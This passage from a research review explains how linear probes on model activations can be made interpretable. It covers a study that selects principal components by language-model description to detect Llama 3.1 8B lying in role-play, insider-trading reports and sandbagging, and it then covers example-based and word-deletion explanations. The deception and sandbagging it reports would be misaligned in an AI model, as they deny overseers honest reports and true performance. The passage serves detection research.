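A short list can transfer well if someone picks the right features. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used principal components of the training activations as features. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama 3.1 8B had a chance to lie. Removing ambiguous replies left 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones, so they had few labelled examples. They then tested the probes on three other datasets: one in which the model reports on a trade that used inside information, one in which it has to answer a direct question about such a trade, and one that tests sandbagging.

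A probe on all 4,096 coordinates reached an AUROC of 0.706 on the trading reports, 0.874 on the direct questions and 0.606 on sandbagging. To see how much better a probe could do with the same training data, Yoo and Skapars started with no components and repeatedly added whichever of the top 100 most improved the score on the new dataset, always using weights from the role-playing data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and AUROC rose to 0.929 on the trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. These results are an upper limit, since the search needs labels from the new dataset and so isn't a usable method.

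The useful components were not the ones the original probe relied on. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components with the largest weights in a probe trained on role-playing, the resulting probe transferred no better than the one on all coordinates. Keeping the components with the most variance also did much worse than the search on both harder datasets. This counts against an ordinary L1 probe, which favours whatever best separates the classes in the training data.

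Their alternative was to choose components by description, before fitting the probe:

1. For each of the 100 components, find the eight training examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest.
2. Have a language model (GPT-5-mini) describe the contrast between the two groups.
3. Have it also rate, from 1 to 10, how useful the component would be for detecting deception in other settings, with low scores for mere wording or habits of style.
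4. Repeat the rating and keep the components that get the top score both times. No score was above 6, and 19 components reached 6 twice.
5. Train the probe on those components.

This raised AUROC on the trading reports from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the upper limit. On sandbagging, AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The probe on all coordinates had already done well on the direct questions, so that dataset shows little. The 19 selected components also beat the 19 with the most variance and the 81 that the procedure rejected.

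The order of the steps may explain why descriptions helped more here than in the tests on SAE latents. Kantamneni and colleagues first picked eight latents by mean difference, so o1 could only remove some of them. In Yoo and Skapars's procedure, the descriptions determined which of 100 components the probe could use. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the idea would be easy to try with a sparse probe. A researcher could have a language model screen the latents for general relevance, which would need no extra labels, and then use the L1 penalty to select among those that pass.

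The descriptions still missed some useful components. In the search, five components were useful for more than one of the new datasets, but only three of them got the top score. One of the other two got a 3 because it seemed to contrast talk of illness and leave with talk of projects. It sounded irrelevant, like the laboratory latent, but it transferred. Yoo and Skapars tested one model and one training set, and they did not change the components while the model was running to check whether the descriptions were accurate.

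A principal component is also harder to interpret than a good latent. It mixes all the coordinates, and its description depends on the 16 most extreme examples. Such examples can be misleading, as they were for Gurnee and colleagues' "prime factors" neuron.

### Reading examples or words instead

A probe can also be readable without a list of features. Leask and Al Moubayed rewrite a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activation vectors, with no loss in performance on the task. This is less surprising than it may sound. The weights of a shrinkage LDA probe are already a weighted sum of the training activations, and the same is true of a logistic regression with an L2 penalty. In the running example, the score of a new answer x is

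s(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b

where x₁ to x₅₀ are the activation vectors of the training answers and cᵢ is the coefficient of answer i. Cutting the sum from 50 terms to ten leaves a detector that scores an answer by its similarity to ten known texts. A person can read those texts, and no dictionary is needed.

The method also avoids the problem of arbitrary axes in the residual stream. Rotating all the activations leaves the similarities unchanged, so the same ten texts with the same coefficients give the same detector. This could help after fine-tuning, which often makes an old probe less accurate. Leask and Al Moubayed show that in some cases part of this drop in accuracy comes from a simple transformation of the activations. If fine-tuning only rotated them, one could run the ten texts through the new model and get a working probe without new labels.

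The reader still has to guess which property of the ten texts matters. An answer about a French king that contains an invented date could be on the list because of the date, the topic or the length. She would have to test her guess on new text, as she would with a latent's description.

Another approach explains one decision at a time. In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Hill (2025) trained penalised logistic regressions on the 4,096 final-layer activations of Llama 2 7B. They used 17 sentence-classification tasks, such as judging whether financial news is positive or negative, and added a question about the class after each sentence. Their main method used an L2 penalty, so the probes were dense.

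Average accuracy was 0.69 with 10 training sentences, 0.75 with 30 and 0.80 with 100. GPT-4, tested in late 2023, averaged 0.77 without any training examples. In most datasets, 60 to 75 labelled sentences per class were enough to beat GPT-4. Current models are much stronger than that version, so the comparison mainly shows how accurate a detector can be with a few dozen labels when the prompt already contains the right question.

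Buckmann and Hill tried an L1 penalty only as a side experiment. They used a lasso to select a limited number of coordinates, then refitted the weights without a penalty. The resulting probe was generally less accurate than the L2 probe when training sets were small, but with larger ones it often came close, in many cases using fewer than five of the 4,096 coordinates.

These four coordinates probably explain very little, even though a list this short is easy to read. The activations were so strongly correlated that ten principal components typically accounted for 63% of their variance. Many coordinates must therefore carry much the same information, and other small sets would probably work about as well. The sparse probes were also less accurate without the question in the prompt, which suggests they depend on the model having already worked out most of the answer.

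The explanations in the paper come from a third probe, which has an L2 penalty and uses only ten principal components. With plenty of training data, it was about 1% less accurate than the full probe. To explain a decision, Buckmann and Hill delete one word at a time and run the shortened sentence through the model again:

importance of word k = s(sentence) − s(sentence without word k)

They tested this on financial news and found the scores fairly stable. Probes trained on different sets of 30 sentences gave similar importance to the words that mattered most, and their average was close to that of probes trained on 200. The two authors also marked the positive and negative words in 30 sentences by hand. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and one author's marks was 0.31. It rose to 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical phrases instead of single words, probably because deleting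 a single word often leaves a broken sentence that the model processes differently.

This is reasonable evidence that the probe reacts to sensible words, though it comes from only 30 sentences in one dataset. Sentiment is an easy case because words like "rose" and "fell" express much of it. By contrast, a date in a hallucinated answer isn't false by itself. Deleting the date can show that the score depends on it, but not why it looked wrong.

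Word deletion would also be a simple way to check the descriptions of the latents in a sparse probe without labelling anything. If a reader thinks one latent responds to exact dates, she can delete the dates from a few answers and see whether that latent switches off while the others stay about the same. If the latent stays on, the description is wrong.
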